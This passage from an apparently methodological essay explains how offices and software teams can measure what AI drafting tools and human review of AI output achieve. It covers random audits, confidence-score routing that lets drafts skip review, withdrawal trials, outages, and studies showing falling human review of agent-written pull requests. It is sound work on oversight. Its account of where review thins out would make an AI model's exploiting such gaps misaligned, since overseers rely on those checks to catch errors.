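An audit also misses any effect that the prospect of review has on how people prepare the draft. Staff who know that a caseworker will read the letter may scan documents carelessly, or they may take more care because a colleague will notice mistakes. Releasing random letters without review after the AI has written them misses this effect too. To measure it, an office would have to assign whole teams or weeks to work without review and tell the staff in advance.

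Graders may also know less than the caseworker did. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun et al., 2026) studied clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical appointments. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the AI's inputs did not support. Such an edit may well be right, for example if the clinician had seen a new test result, but a grader with only the original file would probably mark it as invented. A benefits office has the same problem when a caseworker learns something by phone, so caseworkers should record where each added fact came from.

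### Letting a rule choose the drafts

Reviewing every draft is expensive, so offices have good reason to review only some. Ahuja (*The Checking Problem*, 2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. Making a tool cite its sources and state its confidence reduced the share of output that needed review from 100% to 49%, while keeping errors within the set limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

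A routing rule like this creates the cutoff that drafting tools usually lack. Suppose the benefits office reviews letters on claims worth $500 a month or more and sends the others unreviewed. If the lines fitted to the error rates on each side of the cutoff give 8% without review and 6% with review at $500, then review lowers the error rate at that point by 2 percentage points.

This takes far more claims than random release. If only one claim in ten is close to $500, the office needs about 51,000 claims to get 5,100 near that amount, and fitting the two lines requires still more. The estimate also applies only to claims worth about $500.

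Someone who wants a letter to go out quickly might enter $499, so an unusual number of claims just under $500 would be a warning sign. But rents and benefit rates often cluster at round numbers, so the office should compare the pattern with the months before the rule. If the error rate in the stored drafts jumps at $500 before anyone reviews them, the claims on the two sides are not comparable. The office also has to make sure that no other rule, such as one requiring a supervisor's signature, starts at $500.

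Reviewers may also intervene in cases below the threshold. At Taobao, an algorithm flagged chats that were likely to fail and a person took them over, but staff could also intervene on their own. If caseworkers review 20% of letters just below $500 and all of those just above it, the error rates would be 7.6% and 6%. The researcher divides the 1.6-point fall in errors by the 80-point rise in the share reviewed, and again estimates the effect of review as −2 points.

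#### Confidence scores

A rule that uses the AI's confidence to choose which outputs a person reviews needs further checks. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into policy topics, using eight versions of the instructions and settings. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across the eight versions. But a rule that sent every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have flagged 0.9% of outputs under one version and 41.0% under another.

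In the version that flagged 0.9% of outputs, the model reasoned step by step before answering. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic at one point in its text, which could come before the final answer. Almost every output scored close to one, including the wrong ones. Accuracy was 68.7% among unflagged outputs, which would have skipped review, and 68.5% overall, so the rule barely helped find errors. Under the default version, which flagged 36.0%, unflagged outputs were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall. Yorke did not have people review the flagged outputs, so the study has no estimate of what reviewers would have changed.

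A score that doesn't measure confidence can still support a valid comparison at the cutoff, provided nobody manipulates it and nothing else changes there. If the score were pure noise, the rule would release letters at random. But the office would wrongly believe it was reviewing its riskiest letters, so it should grade drafts across the whole range of scores and check that errors become rarer as confidence rises.

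The tool may also give too few different confidence scores. *READY or Not* (2026) tested AI agents that return verdicts such as "yes", "no" or "medically ambiguous". Many reported only a few levels of confidence, so the share of cases needing review stayed flat and then jumped as the researchers changed their target. With Claude Opus 5, the share rose from 0.8% to 22.4% to 37.9% across three targets. If a tool gives only scores of 80% or 95%, there are no nearly identical drafts on opposite sides of the review cutoff to compare.

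Letters that skip review still need sampling. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), accepting every answer that the AI marked with high confidence and no review flag would have let 1,724 of 1,898 answers skip review. Of those, 87 had scores that differed from the official human score by more than one point.

### Comparing reviewers and busy days

An office that assigns drafts by rota can compare its caseworkers the way researchers compared bail judges. But every draft still gets some review, so a researcher has to estimate what would happen without review.

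Angelova and colleagues handled a similar gap by extending a line to a judge who released everyone below a given risk score. For letters, the equivalent is a reviewer who changes nothing. Suppose three caseworkers review equal shares of the drafts, and the office counts how many claimants phone because they don't understand their letter.

| | Decisions changed | Letters reworded | Claimants who phone |
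|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| Caseworker B | 4% | 40% | 6% |
| Caseworker C | 6% | 70% | 5% |

A line fitted to phone calls and changed decisions puts calls at 8% when caseworkers change no decisions, and a line fitted to calls and reworded letters puts them at 7.3% when caseworkers reword no letters. Neither figure describes a caseworker who makes no edits of either kind. Caseworkers who change more decisions also reword more letters, so these data can't separate the effects of the two kinds of edit.

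The bail method assumes that a judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release or detain. This isn't entirely true even for bail. Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges more often attached conditions such as drug treatment, which might themselves reduce misconduct. The assumption is much less accurate for letters, because a caseworker can affect the claimant through the decision, the figures, the deadline and the tone.

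Edits to medical notes suggest how many channels there could be. Jeong and colleagues sort edits to clinical content into five types: correcting facts, adding omissions, condensing, changing how specific a statement is, and changing how confident it sounds. They also list format and style changes, which often reflect personal taste. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced the AI's wording, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, and that the pattern varied among specialties. In Colorado, the two adjudicators who found the AI's suggested topics most helpful asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used the AI, and their questionnaires also improved.

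A researcher could try to estimate each channel separately, but would need many more reviewers than kinds of edit, and reviewers whose habits don't all vary together. This is unnecessary for errors that graders can find, since the office can audit the drafts directly. A rota is more useful for finding which reviewers correct the most errors. Before using it for this, the office should check that the stored drafts were equally good for each caseworker. If they weren't, somebody has probably been passing the difficult claims to a specialist.

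#### Swings in workload

A researcher can use changes in workload to study what happens when the same people have less time to review. When several caseworkers are off sick, the others have to read more drafts. The researcher records how many drafts are waiting for each caseworker when a new draft arrives, then compares letters from busy days with letters from quiet days.

Reviewer absences allow a better comparison than surges in claims. If a factory closes, the office gets many similar claims at once, and the drafts may be easier or harder than usual. Grading the stored drafts would reveal such a difference. A backlog can also harm claimants directly by delaying their letters, so the comparison is better for measuring errors in the text than phone calls or missed rent.

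Suppose caseworkers spend 12 minutes on each letter on quiet days and send 5.5% of letters with a wrong decision, but on busy days they spend four minutes and send 6.5%. The extra eight minutes of review lower the error rate by one percentage point. Extending a straight line through these figures to zero minutes gives an error rate of 7% without review, but 8% of the drafts are wrong. The line would understate the effect of review because, in Lijo's model, the first minutes of checking find the most errors.

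No field study of AI-generated text in courts, benefits, asylum, insurance or customer service appears to have used reviewers' rotas or workload to estimate the effect of review. Offices that log when each draft arrives, who reviews it and for how long already have most of the data needed for such an estimate.

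## When no human-only group is left

Unlike the review effect, the assistance effect can be measured only with a *human-only group*, meaning comparable cases that people handle without AI output. Most organisations have such a group only while they are introducing the AI.

### A rollout with a waiting list

In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used a waiting list to study AI-drafted replies to patients' messages at a health system in San Diego. Of the 52 physicians who volunteered, 25 chosen at random got the drafts immediately and the other 27 waited 21 days. Another 70 physicians in the same departments did not volunteer and had no drafts during the study. The waiting list meant that the health system didn't have to refuse any volunteer the tool, and those waiting had a reason to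 stay in the study.

Across 10,679 replies, the drafts increased the time physicians spent reading a message by an estimated 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and made replies 17.9% longer (10.1% to 26.2%). Time spent writing fell by 5.9%, but the interval ran from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise. Reading time ended when the physician began a reply, so it probably included reading the AI's draft.

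These estimates combine all three groups. The medians before the rollout and in its first three weeks suggest that the result for length is more reliable than the one for reading time.

| Median, before → first three weeks | Drafts at once | Waiting | Did not volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent reading | 26 → 31 | 25 → 29 | 21 → 22 |
| Characters in the reply | 214 → 304 | 276 → 252 | 210 → 211 |

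Replies became longer only in the group with drafts, but reading time rose almost as much among the physicians still waiting for the tool. That could be chance, or they may have changed how they worked because they knew it was coming. Tai-Seale and colleagues included the 70 non-volunteers partly to guard against this, but those physicians had chosen to stay out and were faster readers from the start.

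The randomized comparison ended after three weeks, when the waiting group began receiving drafts. From then on, the only physicians without drafts were those who had never volunteered. If the hospital gave them drafts too, no comparison group would remain.

### After the last group starts

Suppose a benefits agency introduces its drafting tool in its northern office in March, its southern office in June and its western office in September. A researcher can compare the north with the other two until the end of May, and the north and south with the west until the end of August. From September every office has the tool. Researchers usually drop all the data from after the last group starts, as Callaway and Tsyawo (2023) describe in *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends*. The estimate for March to August remains valid, but the researcher can't update it for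 a later model or for staff who have used the tool for two years.

Using the north as the comparison for the west in September can bias the estimate if the tool is still changing the north's error rate. Suppose errors in the west fall by four points when it gets the tool, while errors in the north fall by another point over the same months because its caseworkers are still learning to use theirs. Difference-in-differences then gives −4 − (−1) = −3 points, which understates the effect because the north's gain from the tool counts as part of the background trend.

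The online petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses Australia as the human-only comparison group for those weeks, so it would miss any effect that took longer to appear. The study also measures access to the tool, not use, because the researchers couldn't reliably tell who had used it.

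Even before every office has the tool, those still waiting are a good comparison only if they carry on as normal. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) notes that using them requires assuming no anticipation. If the western office stops training letter writers in July because the tool is coming in September, its errors may rise and make the tool look better than it is.

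### People who won't work without AI

An office could try to recreate a human-only group by asking people to do some of their work without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this with experienced software developers. The developers choose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decides whether they may use AI on each one. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

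METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimates a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these numbers unreliable. When it surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people for reasons unrelated to AI.

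A small invented example shows which way this biases the result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 10 minutes on 60 of them and 50 minutes on the other 40, so the average saving is

(60 × 10 + 40 × 50) ÷ 100 = 26 minutes.

If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment measures

(60 × 10 + 20 × 50) ÷ 80 = 20 minutes.

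Random assignment still divides the submitted tasks fairly, so 20 minutes is the right answer for those tasks, but it is wrong for the developer's work as a whole.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is, which again understates the benefit. METR therefore thinks AI sped developers up by more than its estimates suggest, but it can't tell from the data how much more. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else in the meantime, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

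Each redesign that METR is considering has a drawback. Randomizing by developer instead of by task would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even fewer would sign up if they might have to give up AI entirely, and METR would need more of them to detect the same effect. METR could set the tasks itself, but they would no longer be the work developers normally do. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. A benefits office is better placed because it decides which claims its caseworkers handle, but caseworkers could still put off difficult claims until the month without AI is over.

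### People who use it anyway

A ban on AI doesn't create a human-only group if people ignore the ban. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. The experiment randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a policy that prohibited language models and 912 to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging papers or drafting reviews.

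Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, software that tries to detect AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. Some of the other 51.8% may have followed the rule, since the software makes mistakes. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, though the survey excluded reviewers the conference had already caught.

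The choice of policy made almost no difference to papers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average difference between the two groups was 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). This is the effect of the policy, not of using a language model. Estimating the effect of use requires dividing this difference by how much the policy changed use, and the two measures of use give very different results.

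| Measure of AI use | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy | Difference | Implied range for the effect of use on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews not classified as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | −0.52 to 0.55 |
| Reviewers who reported any use | 22.5% | 91.5% | 69 points | −0.10 to 0.10 |

If the survey is right, language models hardly changed the scores of the reviewers who followed the policy. If Pangram's estimates are more accurate, the models could have shifted those scores by half a point in either direction. Both calculations are imprecise because they ignore the uncertainty in the measures of use and assume that the policy affected scores only through the kind of use measured. The survey also covered more people than the experiment did. The experiment included only reviewers who had said they would accept either policy, about half of those asked, so it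 left out the people with the strongest views about AI, as METR's study did.

Secret AI use would also shrink the estimate in the benefits office. Suppose that caseworkers who are supposed to work alone secretly paste 40% of their claims into a chatbot, and that the resulting letters are as accurate as those written with the official tool. The group's error rate would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4%. The caseworkers who are allowed to use AI have an error rate of 6%, so the assistance effect would seem to be 2.4 percentage points instead of 4.

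### What taking the AI away measures

If an office blocked every AI tool for a month, its caseworkers would be working alone, but the skilling effect could still distort the comparison. Wang and Baiocchi separate this effect from three others by comparing people with different histories. The error rates below are invented.

| Caseworkers | AI in earlier months | AI this month | Wrong letters |
|---|---|---|---|
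| Never had AI | No | No | 10% |
| Just got AI | No | Yes | 7% |
| Always had AI | Yes | Yes | 6% |
| Just lost AI | Yes | No | 13% |

- The *global effect* compares people who have always had the AI with people who never have: 6 − 10 = −4 points. This is the assistance effect once people are used to the tool.
- The *immediate effect* compares people using it for the first time with people who have never had it: 7 − 10 = −3 points.
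- The *habituation effect* compares long-time users with first-time users: 6 − 7 = −1 point.
- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it: 13 − 10 = +3 points.

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. Here, a negative habituation effect means that caseworkers benefit more from the tool with practice. If the effect were positive, they might have started to trust the tool too much or to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which.

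Blocking the AI for a month compares the last two rows of the table:

effect measured by withdrawal = global effect − skilling effect = −4 − 3 = −7 points.

The withdrawal therefore overstates the AI's benefit by three points, because those points come from the AI solving a problem that it created. The seven points do measure how much worse the letters would be next month if the supplier went out of business, though that difference might shrink as caseworkers got back into practice.

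A withdrawal can also understate the benefit, because people can learn from an AI, so seven points may not be an upper limit. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the gradual introduction of an AI assistant to 5,172 customer support agents and found that it raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. During AI outages, agents still did better than they had before the tool arrived, particularly those who had used it more. If the benefits office's caseworkers learned in the same way and had an 8% error rate after losing the tool, a withdrawal would show a benefit of only two points.

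#### Starting and stopping at different times

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial to estimate all four effects. Some people always have the AI and some never do. Others start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. After the first period, every row of the table above has somebody in it. If a trial lasts a year and people switch monthly, there are 24 possible schedules, so the trial needs at least 24 caseworkers, and far more to give precise results.

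It would be easier to give every caseworker AI drafts for a random half of their claims. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 52 randomized individual decisions. The trouble is that someone who has a draft for half of their claims gets only half as much experience of the AI as someone who always has one. Suppose people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it. Let p be the share of decisions made with AI, m the share of recommendations that are right, and β the increase in agreement from having always had the AI. In a long trial, the benefit is then too low by

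(1 − p) × (2m − 1) × β.

When someone agrees with the AI instead of disagreeing, the chance that a yes-or-no decision is right changes from 1 − m to m, which is where 2m − 1 comes from. If p is 0.5, m is 0.92 and β is 0.1, the trial misses 0.5 × 0.84 × 0.1 = 4.2 percentage points. That is as large as the whole assistance effect at the benefits office. The formula assumes that people become equally more likely to accept good and bad recommendations. Someone who learned to recognise the bad ones would gain more from experience, and the trial would miss more.

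The double wedge avoids this bias, but its estimates are noisier. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, it estimated the global effect more accurately only when the trial had more than about 833 people with β at 0.1, or about 175 with β at 0.2. The median trial in their review had 89 people. An office of that size that only wants the global effect would do better to assign each caseworker to have AI always or never.

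Staggered trials are rare, and only two of the 274 gave people the AI at different times. All of these designs need people who have not used the AI before the trial begins, so an office has to run the trial before it finishes rolling out the AI. New recruits could substitute for a while, but they have less experience, and many will have used a chatbot at university or in their last job.

#### When the model changes during the trial

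Wang and Baiocchi assume that the AI stays the same throughout the trial, but acknowledge that language models don't fit this assumption. Suppliers update the models, and some models adapt to what each user seems to prefer.

Suppose the benefits office's supplier releases a new version halfway through the year. Caseworkers who first use the tool after the release have a 5% error rate, while long-time users still have a 6% rate. The habituation effect has gone from −1 to +1 percentage points. Perhaps the long-time users had learned which parts of the old drafts they could safely skip, and the new version makes mistakes in those parts. Or they may have been getting careless anyway. The office can't tell which unless some of its caseworkers are still using the old version.

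The office could ask the supplier to keep one version running for the whole trial. This would make the four effects easier to interpret, but the office might be about to replace that version by the end, in which case the global effect would describe a tool that was going out of use.

### Comparing heavy and light users

Sometimes an organisation gives everyone the AI on the same day, but people use it to very different degrees. In *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated*, de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2024) show when a researcher can learn from these differences. They call each person's amount of treatment the dose. In the benefits office, the dose could be the share of a caseworker's letters that begin with an AI draft.

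If some people hardly use the tool, they can serve as the comparison group. The effect is then

(average change for everyone − average change for people with a dose near zero) ÷ average dose.

Suppose an agency gives the tool to 500 caseworkers, who on average use it for 60% of their letters. Their error rate falls by 2.9 percentage points over the year, but by only 0.5 points among those who almost never open the tool. The estimated effect for a caseworker who starts every letter from a draft is (−2.9 + 0.5) ÷ 0.6 = −4 points. This estimate is an average across caseworkers that gives more weight to those who use the tool more.

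The method assumes that, without the tool, light users' error rates would have changed in the same way as everyone else's. A researcher can check whether they did in earlier years. The method also assumes that using the tool very little has very little effect. A caseworker who reads three drafts and then copies their layout in every later letter would violate this assumption.

#### Checking for doses near zero

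De Chaisemartin and colleagues provide a simple test of whether doses reach down to zero. It divides the smallest dose by the gap between the smallest and the second smallest. At the usual 5% level, a result above 19 means the doses probably don't reach zero. If the two lightest users have doses of 20% and 21%, the result is 20 ÷ 1 = 20, and the researcher can't treat anyone as a non-user. But if their doses are 20% and 25%, the result is only 4, even though nobody in the agency is near zero, so it helps to look at the doses as well as the test.

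The estimate can also be imprecise, because it relies heavily on a few light users. In one set of simulations by de Chaisemartin and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 89% of the time with 100 people and 93% of the time with 500.

An ordinary regression of the change in errors on the dose would use everyone's data, but it assumes each additional letter drafted with AI helps by the same amount, whoever writes it. If so, and if error rates would otherwise have followed the same trend, the average change in errors must form a straight line when plotted against the dose. De Chaisemartin and colleagues recommend the regression only if tests reject neither the straight line nor the common trend. The choice mattered in their reanalysis of a study of an American tax break for business investment, where their estimate of the effect on employment was about twice as large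 as the regression's.

The effect of AI use seems unlikely to follow a straight line. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks and compared each engineer's weeks of heavier and lighter use of an AI coding assistant. Engineers completed more code changes in weeks when they used it more, but the gains levelled off when use was high. If the benefits agency's results followed the same pattern, a line fitted to moderate and heavy users and extended back to zero would understate the tool's total effect.

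Heilman and colleagues also had to account for engineers doing more of everything in busy weeks, including using AI. They adjusted for the time each engineer spent coding and in a web browser, so their estimate measures how much people finish in a given amount of working time. A caseworker's use of drafts might similarly depend on how many difficult claims came in that week.

#### When everyone uses it a lot

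If even the lightest user starts 30% of letters from a draft, the effect of the drafts is much harder to isolate. Suppose errors fall by 1.7 points among the caseworkers at 30%. The drafts may have removed 1.2 points while other improvements removed 0.5. Or the drafts may have removed 4.7 points while something else, such as a confusing new eligibility rule, added 3. The data fit both explanations equally well. De Chaisemartin and colleagues prove that without a further assumption, the average effect could be any number.

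They offer two assumptions that would help. The first is that the lightest and average users would benefit equally from the first 30%. Comparing them then gives the effect of use beyond 30%, though not the effect of having the tool. The second is that the lightest users' benefit from each AI-drafted letter doesn't exceed a certain multiple of the average benefit. This gives only the direction of the effect. The multiple is the average dose divided by the smallest dose, which here is 60 ÷ 30, or two. If the smallest dose were 10%, the multiple would be six, and the assumption would be easier to believe.

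A researcher willing to guess the largest plausible effect per letter can instead calculate upper and lower bounds. De Chaisemartin and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their paper, but left the bounds out of the current one because they are often too wide to be useful.

### Outages and bans

People lose access to AI during an outage whether or not they agree to, so they can't refuse to take part or withhold tasks. Suppliers often publish the exact times of outages. OpenAI (2026), for example, recorded that some people couldn't use ChatGPT on the web between about 4:39 and 5:19 p.m. Pacific time on 14 July 2026. But a caseworker who loses the drafting tool for 40 minutes can answer emails until it comes back. Comparing letters written during the outage with other letters would then leave out the ones caseworkers put off, which may be the hardest.

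Researchers can use longer outages to measure how much work people postpone. *AIDA* (2026) matches a register of AI outages with the activity of 8,997 accounts that run automated trading programs on a blockchain. An eight-hour outage reduced the number of accounts releasing a new program that day to 0.67 times the usual level. The number stayed low for two more days, then rose to 1.23 times the usual level on the third day after the outage. The total over the four days was about 15% below normal. A researcher who looked only at the first day would have estimated a fall of 33%. Programs already in use kept trading, so a study of trading activity would have missed the effect.

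*AIDA* checked whether failures at cloud computing companies could explain the result, since these sometimes coincide with AI outages and could independently delay new software. Adjusting for them did not change the result. A benefits office should make the same check, because a network fault that blocks the drafting tool may also block the claimant's file.

A comparison group is hard to find as well. According to *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018), estimating an effect from people who lose a treatment requires another group that has it before and after the loss. If only one supplier fails, users of other suppliers can serve as this group, but the affected users may switch to another chatbot. If every supplier fails, nobody can switch, but no group still has a chatbot to serve as the comparison. In early September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and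 Grok all went down on the same day, according to the OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026).

A ban in one country comes closer to what a researcher needs. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, people in other countries kept their access and could serve as a comparison. Most work also can't be put off for four weeks. But ChatGPT was only a few months old, so few Italians can have lost much skill by relying on it, and anyone who really wanted it could get around the block. A ban today would affect people who have used AI for years, and if they had lost skill, it would overstate the benefit of AI. It would also need to cover many more products, or people would switch tools, as most Claude Fable 5 users did when they lost access in June 2026.

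### Choosing which effect to measure

An office that hasn't finished its rollout can still measure the assistance effect without much loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 10% to 6%, it needs about 720 claims handled with the tool and 720 handled by caseworkers who have never had it. At those error rates, withholding the tool from the second group would lead to about 29 more wrong letters, and the office would lose any time the tool would have saved. The office should also keep the second group's letters and the claimants' files, so that graders can later judge them by the same standard as newer letters.

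Once everyone has the tool, more data won't solve the problem. If the office blocked AI for 720 claims, it would be comparing 13% with 6%, and a larger sample would only estimate that seven-point difference more precisely. Comparing heavy and light users might work better, but only if some caseworkers hardly use the tool, and those people are probably unusual in other ways.

For most offices, it is better at this stage to measure the effect of review by auditing drafts and final letters. Few managers whose offices have fully adopted the tool are considering going back to writing letters without it. They are more likely to be considering whether they can review fewer drafts.

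If the office repeats the audit every year, the review effect can also show some loss of skill. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong in both years, and caseworkers correct 30 of them this year but only 20 next year. If the mistakes are no harder to find, the caseworkers are getting worse at catching them, either because they have lost skill or because they are checking less. The office can respond to this decline without knowing how well they would write a letter alone.

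Some decisions still depend on the assistance effect. A legislature may want to know whether the tool was worth buying, or a manager may have to decide whether to renew an expensive contract. If a temporary withdrawal is the only evidence, the office should report the seven points as the short-term effect of losing the tool, not as the benefit of introducing it.

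## Human review of AI-written code

Auditing drafts and final versions requires both texts, and software teams often have them. On GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code, a *pull request* is a proposal to change a project's code. In a *review*, another person or an AI tool examines the proposal and comments on it. An *approval* is a reviewer's recorded statement that the change can go ahead. A *merge* adds the change to the project's main code. Version control software keeps a dated history of these changes, so a researcher can often recover the code an AI submitted (the draft) and the code the team merged (the final version).

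The same history also records outcomes. If a change causes trouble, the team may undo it (a *revert*) or submit a fix for the bug or security flaw. By contrast, a benefits office has no record of a wrong letter if the claimant never complains.

### How often people review it

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents, systems that can edit files and submit the result themselves. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the requests with a recorded review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had both AI and human reviewers, and 10% had only human reviewers.

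Duma and colleagues found that AI-written requests were more likely to have a review than human-written ones in repositories (the stores that hold a project's code and history) where their data included both kinds.

| | Requests | No recorded review |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, in the shared repositories | 9,616 | 29% |
| Human-written, in the shared repositories | 5,574 | 35% |
| AI-written, in all other repositories | 23,980 | 74% |

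The last row follows from the published counts. Across all requests, the AI-written ones went unreviewed 27 percentage points more often than the human-written ones, but in the shared repositories they went unreviewed six points less often. The 27-point gap arises because agents did most of their work in repositories that rarely recorded a review of anything the agents wrote.

The kind of reviewer differed more. In the shared repositories, 8% of the reviewed AI-written requests had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of the reviewed human-written ones. People took part in about 30% of all AI-written requests and 31% of all human-written ones, but they were more likely to be working alongside an AI reviewer when an AI had written the code.

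Even this comparison pools the repositories, so a few busy ones could dominate it. It also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and it counts a request approved without comments as unreviewed.

#### Who counts as a reviewer

The person who set the agent to work is another complication. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed requests from 2,860 repositories and averaged the results across projects.

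| People who took part in the review | AI-written requests | Human-written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who set the agent to work | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of AI-written requests with independent review depends on whether the person who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is treated as the author, that person counts, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48% for human-written requests. It falls to 25.4% if the agent is treated as a tool, because that person is then checking their own work. Researchers studying review have to choose one definition before looking at the results.

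#### Trends over time

Agarwal and colleagues also found that teams became less willing to merge AI-written code unchecked. In mid-2025, more than half of merged AI-written requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, close to the 14% for human-written requests.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

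Both results could be right, because a team can review more of its AI-written pull requests while checking each one less closely. Yu and colleagues can't tell whether reviewers became careless or the agents improved. Either trend could distort a study that only compared the months before and after a new review rule.

### Comments and silent merges

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, each about a specific piece of code. People reviewed AI-written code in 6,519 of them (2.3%). Those conversations had 11.8% more comments on average than conversations in which people reviewed human-written code.

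More comments don't necessarily mean closer scrutiny. Duma and colleagues found that 26% of people's comments on AI-written pull requests in the shared repositories gave an AI agent instructions, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% for human-written pull requests. In one 16-turn conversation, the agent offered to make a separate pull request and then said it couldn't. Comments without instructions didn't all judge the code either, since they included short ones like "thanks".

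Zhong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers' comments led to changes in the merged code. After the first round of human comments, 17.5% of conversations about AI-written code ended with a related change, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. Comparing these percentages doesn't measure the difference in reviewers' influence, because two thirds of the conversations about AI-written code continued past that round with a reply from the agent. Among the conversations that did end there, the figures imply that about 52% led to a change for AI-written code and 48% for human-written code. Later rounds led to changes less often, so reviewers may still have had less influence on AI-written code overall.

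Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, found no comments on 70% of 7,191 AI-written pull requests to popular Python projects. Teams had merged or rejected 4,762 of these uncommented requests. OpenAI's Codex wrote 4,557 of those, and teams merged 95.7% of the Codex requests.

Hasan and colleagues used automated tools to measure the complexity, quality and security of the code before and after each change. The results did not reliably distinguish merged requests from rejected ones. The two groups differed somewhat for Codex, where 30% of merged requests and 47% of rejected ones increased the number of quality warnings, but only about 200 Codex requests were rejected. As with unedited letters, a lack of review comments doesn't show whether anybody checked the code.

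### Why these records don't give the review effect

Comparing how often teams revert reviewed and unreviewed requests can mislead, because people don't choose at random what to review. Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of AI-written changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of AI-written bug fixes. Reviewed changes may therefore fail more often because they were riskier to begin with, as with the heavily edited letters.

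Reviewers say they are selective. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that their willingness to review an AI-written request depended on factors such as its scope, its testing and whether somebody would take responsibility for it. In the same survey, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written request if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*). These are questionnaire answers, and people may be less strict in practice when they have a long queue of requests.

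Automated checks also make the effect of human review harder to measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026, as AI came to write most of its code. The share with a human review fell from 89% to 68% while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and reverts did not become more common.

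The missing human reviews may have been useless, or AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch. The agents may also have made fewer errors to begin with, or people may have skipped review only for the safest changes. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

The amount of human review in the company's records also depends on what counts as a review. The share of requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed near 50%. Counting only comments would have missed more than half of the company's human reviews, though nobody knows how much checking those silent approvals involved.

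To estimate the effect of human review, researchers need something that changes whether a person reviews AI-written code without changing the code itself. METR's developer studies don't provide this, because they compare people working with and without AI.

### Changing the approval rule

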